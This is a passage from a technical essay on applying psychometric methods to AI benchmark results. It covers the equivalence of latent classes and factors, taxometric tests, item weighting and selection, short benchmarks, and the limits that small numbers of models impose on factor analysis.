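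For continuous scores, two equally common classes can also reproduce the covariances of any single factor, if their averages on each item j differ by 2λⱼ, where λⱼ is the item's loading on that factor. K classes need at most K − 1 factors, because two average profiles lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and so on. They need fewer if, for example, three profiles fall on one line. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* simulates 200 sets of answers to meaningless questions, each in one of four styles, such as always choosing nearly the same option. It reports that a single factor fitted these answers perfectly, although the four styles had no natural order.

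The large single factors in the previous section are therefore compatible with two types of AI model, one strong and one weak. Covariances alone cannot distinguish these two types from a continuous spread. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) notes that the two statistical models are no longer equivalent when researchers fit them to the whole distribution of scores.

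### Peaks, gaps and the fit of statistical models

The simplest check is to plot the scores. With a long battery, a plot is good at revealing the simplest kind of type, in which members of a class differ only by chance. With 100 items, nearly all members of the strong class above would score between 84% and 96%, and nearly all members of the weak class between 12% and 28%, so even 20 models would form two obvious clumps.

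Members of a real type would probably also differ in ability, and adding items does not reduce that variation. Two equally common bell-shaped groups merge into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. At exactly two, the combined distribution is slightly flatter than a bell curve, with a kurtosis of 2.5 instead of 3. With 30 models, the standard error of the kurtosis is about 0.9, and it would take about 380 models for the difference to reach two standard errors.

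Gaps can also mislead when there are few models. If 30 models have scores drawn at random from an even spread, the widest gap between neighbours will be about four times the average gap. A researcher who splits the models at the widest gap will usually find the split convincing, even if there are no separate types.

Even two clear peaks in one column do not establish two types. Newman (2025), in *Mixture models for data with unknown distributions*, gives the example of a basket of fruit. Apples are mostly red or green, so a method that models each kind of fruit with a single bell-shaped range of colours may count apples as two kinds. Newman's alternative allows several peaks within a group, but it needs several measurements of each piece of fruit, because colour alone cannot show whether two peaks come from one kind of fruit or two.

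A more formal approach is to compare how well two models fit the same data: a mixture model, which assumes separate groups, and a factor model, which assumes a continuous scale. A Gaussian mixture treats the distribution of scores as a weighted sum of bell curves, one for each group. A good fit alone is weak evidence of separate groups because, as Scrucca and colleagues point out, enough bell curves can reproduce any continuous distribution. The mixture has to fit better than the factor model after a penalty for its extra parameters.

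Lubke and Neale (2008), in *Distinguishing between latent classes and continuous factors with categorical outcomes*, study factor mixtures, hybrid models in which the members of each class also vary along factors. Their earlier simulations show why researchers should include these hybrids in the comparison. Fitting only classes can produce too many classes when the data come from continuous factors, and fitting only factors can produce too many factors when the population is mixed. Comparing all the alternatives usually identified the right model, but success depended on how far apart the classes were and how many cases each contained.

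### Taxometric tests

Taxometric tests look for a boundary between two groups without assuming bell curves. The psychologist Paul Meehl and colleagues developed them to ask whether vulnerability to schizophrenia is a category or a matter of degree. One of these tests, MAXCOV (short for "maximum covariance"), follows directly from the formula for two classes:

1. Sort the cases by their score on one measure and divide them into slices, from lowest to highest.
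2. Within each slice, calculate the covariance between two other measures.
3. Plot the covariances from the lowest slice to the highest.

If there are two classes, the lowest slice consists almost entirely of one class and the highest almost entirely of the other. The measures are unrelated within a single class, so their covariance is close to zero at both ends. It peaks in the slice with an equal mix of the two classes, where π(1 − π) is largest. In the example with pass rates of 90% and 20%, the covariance would rise from 0 to 0.1225 and fall back to 0. If the models varied along a continuous scale instead, the covariance would be roughly the same in every slice.

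Researchers used to judge such plots by eye. Since 2007 most have used the Comparison Curve Fit Index (CCFI), which compares the real curve with curves from two sets of simulated data, one with categories and one with a continuous dimension:

CCFI = distance from the dimensional curve / (distance from the dimensional curve + distance from the categorical curve)

A comparison curve fit index (CCFI) above 0.55 favours categories, a value below 0.45 favours a dimension, and anything between is ambiguous. *Dimensions over categories*, by Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, reports that the average CCFI from several taxometric tests gave the right answer 99.4% of the time in simulations.

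The change of method greatly reduced the number of categories researchers found. *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2012) reviewed 311 taxometric findings, of which 38.9% favoured categories, and estimated the true figure at 14% after allowing for weaknesses in the studies. In the later review of 502 findings, 16.7% of the 317 that used the CCFI favoured categories, compared with 57.8% of the rest. Normal personality was among the areas with strong evidence for dimensions. Haslam and colleagues still list six plausible categories, including autism and problem gambling.

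The median sample in that review was about 965 people. Divided into ten slices, it would give about 97 people per slice, enough for a rough estimate of covariance. A sample of 30 models would give only three per slice, which is far too few. The three clustering studies compared earlier had 11 to 19 models each, too few for a useful taxometric test.

A gap in the sample can make a continuous trait look like separate types, however large the sample is. In *Categories or dimensions*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) simulated studies of a continuous trait in which clinical and non-clinical groups were recruited separately and then merged. Taxometric tests consistently indicated categories that did not exist. This practice was very common among published studies that reported categories, especially for autism. A study of AI models has the same flaw if it tests only the leading systems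 and a few small ones that run on a laptop.

### Four personality types

The best-known recent claim about human types comes from *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types* (Gerlach, Farb and colleagues, 2018). The study analysed questionnaires from more than 1.5 million people in four data sets, far more data than any study of AI models could use. It scored each person on five traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Plots of one or two traits at a time showed no obvious clusters apart from a peak at the average.

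They then fitted Gaussian mixtures, and the standard criteria gave 13 clusters, according to *On “New” Personality Types* by Ones and Wiernik. To find out which were real, Gerlach and colleagues compared the density of people at each cluster's centre with the density in randomised data, in which each trait kept its own distribution but was independent of the others. Four clusters passed this test, though the researchers warn that these were found among a much larger number of spurious ones.

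Freudenstein and colleagues replied in 2019 with the comment *Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive*. Only 42% of people belonged to exactly one of the four types, and some of the data sets produced more than four types. They urged practitioners to keep measuring traits on scales.

Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral, who had reported the four types, agreed in *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019) that nobody should use the types in practice yet. They wrote that they had never meant to assign everyone to a type, only to show that some regions of the trait space are more crowded than expected. They attributed the extra clusters to shorter questionnaires, which measure traits less precisely, and said that this was why they had claimed "at least" four types. Under a stricter definition of membership, which they consider more appropriate,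 only 5% of people belong to any type.

Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) made a different criticism in *Commentary: A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*. They simulated two traits whose joint distribution had a single peak but was skewed, with a longer tail on one side. The best-fitting mixture used seven bell curves to reproduce this shape, and three of them passed the density test as "meaningful clusters". Those three contained 45.5% of the simulated people, close to the 42% in the real data. Katahira and colleagues did not measure how much skew had affected the real result.

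In Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019), *Reply to Katahira et al.*, the original team conceded that skew can create false clusters but argued that it does not explain all of theirs. They divided the trait space into 32 regions by whether each trait was above or below average. Three of the four types lay in regions with many more people than skewed but independent traits would produce. This rules out skew alone, but not Katahira and colleagues' explanation, which requires skewed traits that also depend on each other.

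Their reply also shows how hard it is to tell separate types from a continuous spread by fit. With 145,388 simulated people, a test only just rejected the hypothesis that the skewed data came from seven groups (p = 0.012). Benchmark scores are often skewed too, because they cannot exceed 100%. A study of 30 models could not realistically make the same distinction.

### Items that work differently in different groups

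Types could also differ in what makes an item hard. Standard methods assume that each item works the same way for every model. In item response theory, the family of methods behind many modern exams, a common formula for the chance of passing is:

P(model i passes item j) = 1/(1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A mixture version adds hidden groups and gives each group g its own values, aⱼg and bⱼg. Models in the same group differ only in ability, and which items are hard varies between groups.

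Suppose a coding item has a difficulty of −1 in group 1 and +1 in group 2, a chart item has the reverse, and both have a = 1. Two models with an ability of 0, one from each group, have the same expected total. But the model from group 1 passes the coding item 73% of the time and the chart item 27% of the time, and the model from group 2 does the opposite. Comparing their abilities makes sense only if some other items work the same way in both groups and tie the two scales together.

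*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) proposes mixtures of this kind for leaderboards but does not fit one. Researchers who already suspect particular groups, such as two architectures, can test directly whether an item is harder for one group than for the other among models of equal ability. They would use a mixture to find groups that nobody has specified.

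The small number of models is again an obstacle. With 100 items and two groups, the formula has 400 item parameters to estimate. For ordinary factor analysis, Federiakin uses each model's average score on a whole benchmark, which leaves only a few columns of data. But averaging can hide the group differences that a mixture is meant to detect. If half of a benchmark's items favour one group and half favour the other, the two groups may have the same average.

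### The case for and against real types

The best argument for real types is that developers make some yes-or-no choices, such as whether to train a model on images and whether to train it to write out long reasoning before answering. One such choice can change results on many items at once. Federiakin considers it entirely plausible that differences in architecture, training data and fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) give models fundamentally different ways of representing the world, so that the same question measures different things in different models.

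Federiakin's data may show a trace of this. Among 1,543 models, scores for following precise formatting instructions correlated at −0.11 with scores for multi-step reasoning about long stories, after a general factor was removed. One explanation Federiakin suggests is that some developers tune models for strict compliance and short answers, and others for open-ended reasoning. That could mean two types, but the correlation is very small, and a continuous trade-off would fit it just as well because of the class–factor equivalence.

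The argument for a continuum is that most of what developers vary comes in amounts, such as model size, the quantity of data and the length of training. Companies also copy each other's methods and improve their models in small steps. Federiakin found a general factor on two versions of a leaderboard, with 3,792 and 1,543 models. Ability generally rose with model size, though by less among the largest models. Two separate types would also produce a general factor, so the factor is not evidence against types. The gradual rise with size is better evidence for a continuum.

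Evidence from people also supports a continuum, but it applies only partly to AI. Toffalini and colleagues link the continuous spread of conditions such as ADHD to the combined effect of many genes, and many small influences tend to blur boundaries. In AI, a few large choices by a few companies could produce sharper divisions. Separate types are therefore most plausible for behaviours that depend on a single on-or-off choice, such as reading images, and least plausible for overall ability.

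A real gap between released models could still exist only because of which models companies choose to release. On the older leaderboard that Federiakin analysed, many models were small and another group had about 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with fewer in between. If ability depends smoothly on size, those popular sizes alone would produce clumps of scores. Developers could check by testing models of intermediate size, or versions saved partway through training. If the behaviour changes gradually across them, the gap reflects which models were released, and the models differ only in degree.

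## How the choice of test items shapes the groups

The same models can form different groups when the battery changes. Suppose a battery measures two tendencies, refusing harmless requests and flattering the user. Models A and B refuse, while C and D do not. A and C flatter, while B and D do not. Each model behaves the same way on every item about a given tendency, scoring 1 if it refuses or flatters and 0 if it doesn't. The squared distance between two models is then the number of items on which they differ:

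| Pair | Differ in | 10 refusal, 2 flattery | 2 refusal, 10 flattery | 6 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, C and D | Flattery | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| A and C, B and D | Refusal | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| A and D, B and C | Both | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With ten refusal items and two flattery items, the groups are {A, B} and {C, D}. With two refusal items and ten flattery items, they are {A, C} and {B, D}, although the models have not changed. Each grouping accounts for 83% of the variance on its own battery and has an average silhouette of 0.57, so neither measure gives a reason to prefer one battery over the other.

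With six refusal items and six flattery items, the two groupings fit equally well. The four models' scores form the corners of a square, so any division into two pairs is arbitrary. Refusal and flattery are unrelated among these models, so two separate scales describe them better than two types do.

### Topics as weights

The number of items on a topic acts as a weight. If topic t has nₜ items, and two models' average squared difference on those items is dₜ², then:

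squared distance = Σ nₜdₜ²

The questionnaires in a real battery can differ greatly in length. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 50 models to 45 psychological questionnaires in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. The shortest questionnaires, such as one on life satisfaction, had five items, and the longest, a personality inventory, had 100. With one column per item, the personality inventory could have 20 times as much influence on the groups as the life satisfaction questionnaire.

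Block weighting removes this imbalance by giving every topic the same total weight, for example by dividing each topic's contribution to the squared distance by nₜ. Plisiecki and colleagues do something similar by reducing each questionnaire to one standardised score.

Equal weights still depend on how the researcher defines a topic. Splitting "refusal" into "medical refusals" and "legal refusals" would double its weight. Scores for topics with few items also tend to be less reliable. If items on a topic correlate at 0.2 on average, the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives a reliability of 0.71 for ten items and 0.33 for two. Block weighting still gives both topics the same influence.

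In one extreme case, only two of the 50 models gave usable answers to one of the 45 questionnaires, which was about coping with stress. Plisiecki and colleagues gave the other 48 models a score of zero and then standardised the scores, which put one of the two models five standard deviations above the average and the other five below. The standardised scores have as much variance as those for any other questionnaire, but all of it comes from these two models.

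### Duplicate, constant and noisy items

Near-duplicate items can create a factor of their own. Suppose 30 models take nine unrelated items and five rewordings of a tenth, and the rewordings correlate with one another at 0.9. The rewordings produce a factor with an eigenvalue of about 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6, or a third of the total variance. Parallel analysis would keep this factor, because the random threshold for a table of this shape is only about 3. That threshold is calculated after shuffling each column separately, which removes the correlations between the rewordings, so it doesn't account for duplicates.

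The remedy is to remove duplicate items. Plisiecki and colleagues dropped one questionnaire because they could see from the texts that 33 of its 36 items also appeared in another. Removing items by correlation alone is riskier, because two items may correlate at 0.9 through shared wording or through a tendency that drives both. In the second case, removing one discards evidence for a real factor and loses the extra precision of asking about the same thing several times.

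Constant items, which every model answers alike, can't separate models, so they also reduce a topic's real weight in the grouping. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) screened 11 public benchmarks by giving three models 30 random items from each, ten times per item. Only 7% to 27% of items left room for results to differ on three widely used benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval. At those rates, a topic with 100 items may have the influence of only 7 to 27.

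Removing constant items saves money and leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. But the set of constant items depends on the models tested. If every leading model refuses to help with a weapon, pruning removes every item about weapons, and the battery can no longer identify a new model that complies.

Noisy items make real groups harder to detect. Suppose we add 100 items to the battery of ten refusal items and two flattery items, and every model answers the new items at random, with a 50% chance of a 1 on each. Any two models differ on about 50 of the new items, so A's expected squared distances become 52 to B and 60 to C. The difference between these squared distances now has a standard deviation of about 7, and A is closer to C than to B about 11% of the time.

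Scoring by topic almost eliminates this noise. If the 100 random items form one topic, every model's average on it is close to 0.5. The topic then adds only about 0.005 to the squared distance between two models, compared with 1 for a real difference in flattery. Standardising the topic scores afterwards would undo this benefit.

Averaging also hides differences within a topic. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the results of 1,348 models on the 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On one 250-item task, two closely related models gave 109 and 113 correct answers, so a topic score would make them look almost identical. But the first did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the second did about 35 points better when it was C.

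Noise does less harm to the claim that questionnaire scores share structure than to claims about which group a model belongs to. Plisiecki and colleagues deliberately left their models' random variation in place because it weakens correlations and makes shared structure harder to find. They still found one component that accounted for 47.1% of the variance between questionnaire scores, so noise is unlikely to have created it. In a clustering, however, noise can move a model into the wrong group.

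### Choosing the most informative items

Instead of pruning by hand, a researcher can keep the items that are statistically most informative. In item response theory, an item's Fisher information measures how much it contributes to the precision of an ability estimate. With the formula for the chance of passing given earlier, it is:

information = aⱼ²P(1 − P)

Here P is the chance of passing, and aⱼ is the item's sharpness, as before. Information is highest when P is 50%, which happens when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty.

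The best items therefore depend on the ability level. At an ability of −1, an easy, sharp item (a = 2, difficulty −1) has an information value of 1.00, while a harder, less sharp one (a = 1, difficulty +1) has a value of 0.10. At an ability of +1, the values are 0.07 and 0.25, so the harder item is more informative.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, measured how much this matters in practice. They gave 102 models a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. For each language, they selected the most informative half of the problems at three assumed levels of ability, and compared the selections by dividing the number of shared items by the number that appeared in either:

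| Ability levels compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| −1 and 0 | 0.64 |
| 0 and +1 | 0.43 |
| −1 and +1 | 0.23 |

Two halves chosen at random would have an overlap of about 0.33. The halves chosen for weak and strong models overlapped less, sharing roughly 47 of their 125 items. A simpler version of the formula, in which every item has the same sharpness, gave more stable selections, with overlaps of 0.73 and 0.84 for the first two comparisons.

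A study that groups models using the half of the items chosen for weak models will mostly find distinctions among weak models, because strong models pass nearly all of those items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) avoids choosing a single ability level by adding up each item's information over all the models in a training set. This total favours items suited to the ability level of most of those models. If 20 of 25 are strong, the chosen items will mainly separate strong models from one another.

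A more basic problem for finding types is that this kind of information concerns only one ability. Under the formula, two models of equal ability have the same chance of passing any given item, so any difference in the shape of their profiles counts as noise. An item that depends mostly on another trait will usually get a low aⱼ, and the selection will drop it. For example, if refusal items dominate the estimate of a general "safety" ability, the selection is most likely to drop the flattery items.

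Luo and colleagues use a statistical model that does allow for shape. It places models and items on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them:

log-odds of passing = θᵢ − bⱼ − distance between model i and item j

Two models with the same ability can then do well on different items. The map also helped predict held-out answers, even after the researchers allowed for each model's strengths on particular tasks and particular correct answers. Some differences in shape are therefore consistent enough to predict results, at least for the same models and items.

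### Short batteries

Many short batteries come from selection methods of this kind. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated models' scores on MMLU's 14,000 questions from 100 curated ones. *metabench* used results from more than 5,000 models to find the most informative of 28,632 items in six benchmarks. Both were designed to reproduce scores on the full benchmarks rather than to preserve profiles.

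Later tests show that very short batteries often fail even to rank models reliably. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) checked whether methods for choosing test items ranked pairs of models the same way as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. With ten items, no method did this for models 3.5 percentage points apart on MMLU-Pro. Ranking models with similar scores this reliably often took as many as 250 items, and with that many, random selection did about as well as the specialised methods.

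Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and found no reduction that is safe for all benchmarks. They warn that a subset of questions can preserve the overall ranking and still distort the gaps between scores. For example, in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-4-12B was 2.9 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions about social bias. On subsets about an eighth of that size, the average gap was 4.9 points, though the order stayed the same.

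Preserving the shape of a profile is even harder. Luo and colleagues compare a version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini with a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Their totals on BBH differ by only 14 correct answers, but on 2,158 of the 5,761 items one model is right and the other wrong. A short set of test items could reproduce both totals exactly without showing where the models differ.

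A random sample of 100 items would give a fair estimate of how often the two models disagree, which is on about 37% of items. It would be much less useful for finding which tasks they disagree on, since it would have only about four items for each of BBH's 24 tasks. For example, the models scored 92% and 56% on a task about the order of adjectives, but with four items, the standard error of that 36-point gap is about 28 points.

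Some methods fill in the rest of the profile by predicting a model's answers to items it never took. Ling and colleagues point out that such predictions rely on patterns in earlier models' results, which may not hold for new models. A new type of model could therefore look like an existing type.

Researchers who use a short battery to find groups should at least check whether their item-selection method would choose the same items again. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) measures this on a scale where 0 means every item is equally likely to be chosen and 1 means the method picks the same set every time. A high value shows only that the selection is repeatable. To test whether the short battery gives the same groups as the full one, researchers need to cluster the same models on both.

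### Wording, language and answer format

Two batteries on the same topics can use different kinds of items. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, profiled the values and personality traits of eight models in two ways. One used standard questionnaires. The other measured how likely each model was to produce ready-made replies to real users' queries. Ratings by 681 people had linked the replies to particular values and traits.

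For each model, the researchers compared how the methods ranked the values and traits. Two questionnaires on the same subject agreed well, with average rank correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. Agreement between questionnaires and realistic replies was only 0.11 to 0.31. The personality figures are imprecise because each ranking covers just five traits, but the ten values show the same gap.

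The trait a questionnaire item measures is often obvious from its wording. When Song and colleagues reworded items to hide the trait, models answered less consistently across items about the same trait. Some of the tidy factors found with questionnaires may therefore come from models detecting which trait the items share.

Translating a battery also changes the difficulty and sharpness of its items. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, Dhar and colleagues found that 48% of the mathematics problems differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. On a translated version of MMLU, the share ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. Sharpness changed even more between languages than difficulty did, so items chosen as informative in English may be a poor choice in Swahili.

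The answer format can produce groups that have little to do with the subject of the questions. In one BBH task, models must decide whether a person is telling the truth. One model got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, as a model that always chose "Yes" would. Another did the reverse. Both scored about 50%, yet they differ on all 250 items, the largest distance possible. A model that got 229 right is closer to each of them than they are to each other.

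Using equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" items makes the totals fair but barely changes these distances. Scoring by task would put the two weak models only 2.4 percentage points apart, but it would again hide the difference in how they answer.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the scoring method contributes to such patterns. They gave 18 models multiple-choice questions and scored the probability of either the option's letter or its full text. With the same prompt, scoring the letters made items with the same correct answer cluster more strongly on the map, by a modest 0.06 to 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete clustering.

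A researcher can instead estimate how much each model favours particular answers and remove that effect from its score. In the same experiment, this correction made the ranking of models less similar to the ranking from scoring full text. Researchers therefore still need to choose a suitable format, even if they correct the scores afterwards.

### Leaving items out

A leave-items-out test measures how far the groups depend on the particular items in a battery:

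1. Draw a random half of the items within each topic, so that every topic keeps its share of the battery.
2. Recalculate the profiles and distances, and cluster the models with the same method and number of groups.
3. Repeat many times, for example 1,000.
4. For each pair of models, count the share of repeats in which they land in the same group.

If two models share a group in 95% of repeats, each using half the battery, their pairing does not depend much on particular items. That percentage should be compared with the rate expected by chance, which depends on the size of the groups. If 24 models form three groups of eight, two models placed at random share a group about 30% of the time (7/23). Half the battery also gives noisier distances than the whole, so the test tends to understate how stable the grouping from the full battery is.

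The test can miss the problem in the refusal and flattery example. Halving the first battery leaves five refusal items and one flattery item, and A and B stay together in every repeat. Redrawing items within topics can't show that the grouping depends on the balance between topics, so a second version of the test leaves out whole topics or changes their weights. Without the refusal items, A groups with C. This version matters most when a battery covers very few topics, as with the claim about two clusters of metaphors, which came from a single topic.

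Plisiecki and colleagues did something close to the second version. They drew 45 questionnaires at random, allowing repeats, recalculated every model's position on the main component, and did this 1,000 times. The resulting intervals show how much each position depends on the choice of questionnaires, but not how much it depends on the items within each one, because the item weights stayed fixed.

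Drawing questionnaires with repeats is less suitable for testing groups. On average, each draw includes only about 63% of the questionnaires, some of them more than once. The duplicates give some topics extra weight and can create factors of their own. Drawing half of the topics without repeats avoids this.

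## When there are fewer models than items

Changing the evaluation items shows how much a grouping depends on them, but it cannot make up for having too few models. When there are more items than models, some kinds of factor analysis cannot run, and the rest produce large factors even from random numbers.

### The rank limit

Two points lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and N points fit into N − 1 dimensions. The profiles of 24 models can therefore differ in at most 23 independent ways, however many items the battery contains. In statistical terms, the matrix of correlations between items has a rank of at most N − 1, where N is the number of models.

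The eigenvalues of that matrix still add up to p, but at most N − 1 of them can be above zero. With 29 models and 428 items, 28 eigenvalues add up to 428, an average of about 15. Even in random data, the smallest of the 28 would be about 8, so Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, would keep them all.

Plisiecki and colleagues ran into this limit several times. Only two models completed the stress questionnaire, and the first component accounted for 100% of the variance. The researchers point out that this was inevitable, because two profiles can differ only along a single line.

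The study's parallel analysis kept 30 dimensions for each of two long personality questionnaires, the most possible with the 31 models that completed them. This must be wrong, because the real and random eigenvalues have the same total, so the real ones cannot all be larger. The most likely cause is that the program also counted rounding errors in the eigenvalues that should be zero. This does not affect the main finding, which uses only the first dimension of each questionnaire.

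A correlation matrix with a rank below p has no inverse, and several methods need one, including maximum likelihood factor analysis and most forms of confirmatory factor analysis. PCA and clustering don't need an inverse, so they still return an answer. Plisiecki and colleagues switch from factor analysis to PCA whenever the models with complete answers do not outnumber the items.

In a regression with 24 models and 37 scores, some weighted sum of the scores will almost always reproduce any list of 24 numbers exactly, whether those numbers are the models' release dates or the lengths of their names. A perfect fit to these models is therefore no evidence that the scores can predict anything about a new one.

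### Large factors in random data

In a table of unrelated columns, the largest eigenvalue is approximately:

noise ceiling = (1 + √(p/N))²

| Models (N) | Columns (p) | Noise ceiling | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 37 | 5.0 | 14% |
| 25 | 240 | 16.8 | 7% |
| 29 | 428 | 23.4 | 5% |

Genetic data often have the same shape, with few people and many genes. *Spectral gene set enrichment (SGSE)*, which presents a method for analysing such data, uses nearly the same formula and cites evidence that the underlying theory works well even for a table of five rows and 20 columns. The ceiling is a typical value for random data. Parallel analysis sets a slightly higher threshold, which is 5.34 for Petrova and Burden's 24 models and 37 behaviours.

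A factor with an eigenvalue of 23 accounts for as much variance as 23 separate items, but that alone does not make it meaningful. In random data with 29 models and 428 items, about 37 items would have loadings above 0.40 in absolute value on the largest factor. A researcher who looked for a theme in those items would probably find one.

Larger samples can support more factors because the ceiling falls as N rises. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* measured 19 traits in many variants of three models. Parallel analysis supported one or two factors with 14 to 18 variants of a model, and three or four with 73 to 89. The lower ceiling explains much of this difference. By the formula, the ceiling for 19 traits is about 4.4 with 16 variants and 2.2 with 80, so a medium-sized factor exceeds it only in the larger sample. The larger samples also included variants made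 in other ways, which may have added real differences.

Pass/fail results need their own null distribution. Suppose a battery has 100 hard, unrelated items, and exactly one of 29 models passes each. Two items correlate perfectly whenever the same model passes both, which would happen by chance in about 170 pairs. Normally distributed random data would contain no such pairs, so it makes a poor comparison. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) instead simulated yes/no tables with the same shape and pass rates as HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Several real eigenvalues exceeded the random cutoff, which counts against a single safety dimension. However, one trait can produce extra factors in yes/no data if the items differ greatly in difficulty. The study uses this check only for screening and relies more on fitted statistical models.

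Having more models than columns doesn't remove the problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) ran a PCA on five safety and capability scores from 18 models. The first component explained 48.7% of the variance, above the study's 40% rule for a meaningful component. With ranks instead of scores, the share fell to 40.8%. That still met the rule, but the corresponding eigenvalue of 2.04 was below the random threshold of 2.18. The study concluded that the results gave no grounds for claiming a safety factor.

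### Items, runs and models

A study can have many items, many runs or many models, and each helps with a different problem.

Adding items makes the estimated distance between two models more precise. If two models agree on 70% of p items, the standard error of that rate is √(0.7 × 0.3/p), which falls from 0.065 with 50 items to 0.014 with 1,000. Federiakin notes that the measurement error in a model's score becomes negligible on a long enough benchmark. A developer can therefore track the progress of a single model (N = 1), but estimating how abilities relate to one another requires many models.

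More runs reduce the random variation in each cell, but they don't add models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* therefore gives each of a model's 15 runs a weight of 1/15. Without the weights, its 25 models would be counted as 375, and the noise ceiling for its 240 items would appear to be 3.2 instead of 16.8. Because runs differ slightly, the extra rows can also make the correlation matrix invertible. Calculations that need the inverse will then run, but the added dimensions contain only noise between runs.

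Learning more about models in general requires testing more models. If two tendencies have a correlation of 0.5 across 30 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73. Extra items would not narrow it, even if they measured both tendencies perfectly. With 300 models, the interval would be 0.41 to 0.58. Loadings have the same problem. If an item's loading is estimated at 0.3 from 29 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.60, even if the researcher knows every model's exact position on the factor.

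*A Guide for Sparse PCA* describes a more general theorem by Johnstone and Lu. As a table grows, the estimated first component converges to the true one only if the number of columns becomes negligible compared with the number of rows.

A pattern in a few models can also vanish when a study adds more. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared how well models judged whether an AI agent's actions were safe with how well they refused harmful tasks. In a small set of models, those that did well on one test did badly on the other, which looked like a trade-off. This pattern disappeared in the full set of 18 models.

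The population of AI models is poorly defined. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, five times each. They chose not to run a factor analysis or calculate Cronbach's alpha because both require a sample of individuals, and they argue that it is unclear what a sample of language models would look like. Some researchers create a larger sample by telling one model to play many different people, but the results may then depend on which people they choose. Adding real models avoids that problem, although related models add less information than independent ones.

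### A study with 29 models and 428 items

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, worked out what can be learned about many items from few models. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject areas, such as mathematics, chemistry and the humanities. Reports often give a separate score for each subject, which suggests that the subjects measure separate abilities, and Sharma and colleagues tested whether they do.

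They started with 37 models and 513 multiple-choice questions without images, and recorded one answer per question. They removed eight models with too many missing answers, then 85 questions that all the remaining models got wrong. On the 428 questions left, the average score was 17%.

Sharma and colleagues first used item response theory to estimate each item's difficulty and sharpness. With only 29 results per item, many of the estimates were unstable. If all the models above some level of ability pass an item and all those below it fail, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated sharpness grows without limit. Depending on the calculation's random starting point, between 14% and 26% of the items had sharpness estimates above 5, which they capped at 5. The estimated difficulties also changed with the starting point, though the hardest and easiest subjects and the top-ranked models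 stayed the same.

The rank limit ruled out confirmatory factor analysis, the standard way to test for separate abilities, so Sharma and colleagues used four statistics that don't require inverting a matrix. For the main one, they treated each item as a point with 29 coordinates, one for each model's result, and used PCA to reduce these to three. If subjects measure separate abilities, items on the same subject should lie close together, and the subject labels should explain much of the variance between items.

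The labels explained 3.5% of the variance. To find out how much they would explain by chance, Sharma and colleagues simulated 500 tables with 29 models and 428 items, keeping the real items' estimated difficulty and sharpness but giving each model a single ability. In these tables the labels explained 3.1% on average, and more than 4.2% in only one table in 20, so the real figure is no evidence of separate abilities.

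The choice of null distribution probably decided this result. Labels assigned to items at random would explain only about 1.6% of the variance (7/427, for eight subjects and 428 items). The simulated figure is higher, most likely because subjects differ in difficulty and items of similar difficulty lie close together. A researcher who had shuffled the labels instead would have used a lower cutoff and might well have concluded that the subjects measure separate abilities.

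The table below gives all four statistics. "Power" is the chance that a test detects real structure, which here means separate abilities that correlate at 0.8.

| Statistic | Real data | Average with one ability | One-ability tables at least as extreme | Power at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between items explained by subject | 3.5% | 3.1% | 25% | 79% |
| Extra correlation between items on the same subject (in standard deviations) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 35% | 55–72% |
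| Lowest correlation between ability in one subject and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 36% | 17–21% |
| Median correlation between accuracy in two subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.6% | 26–31% |

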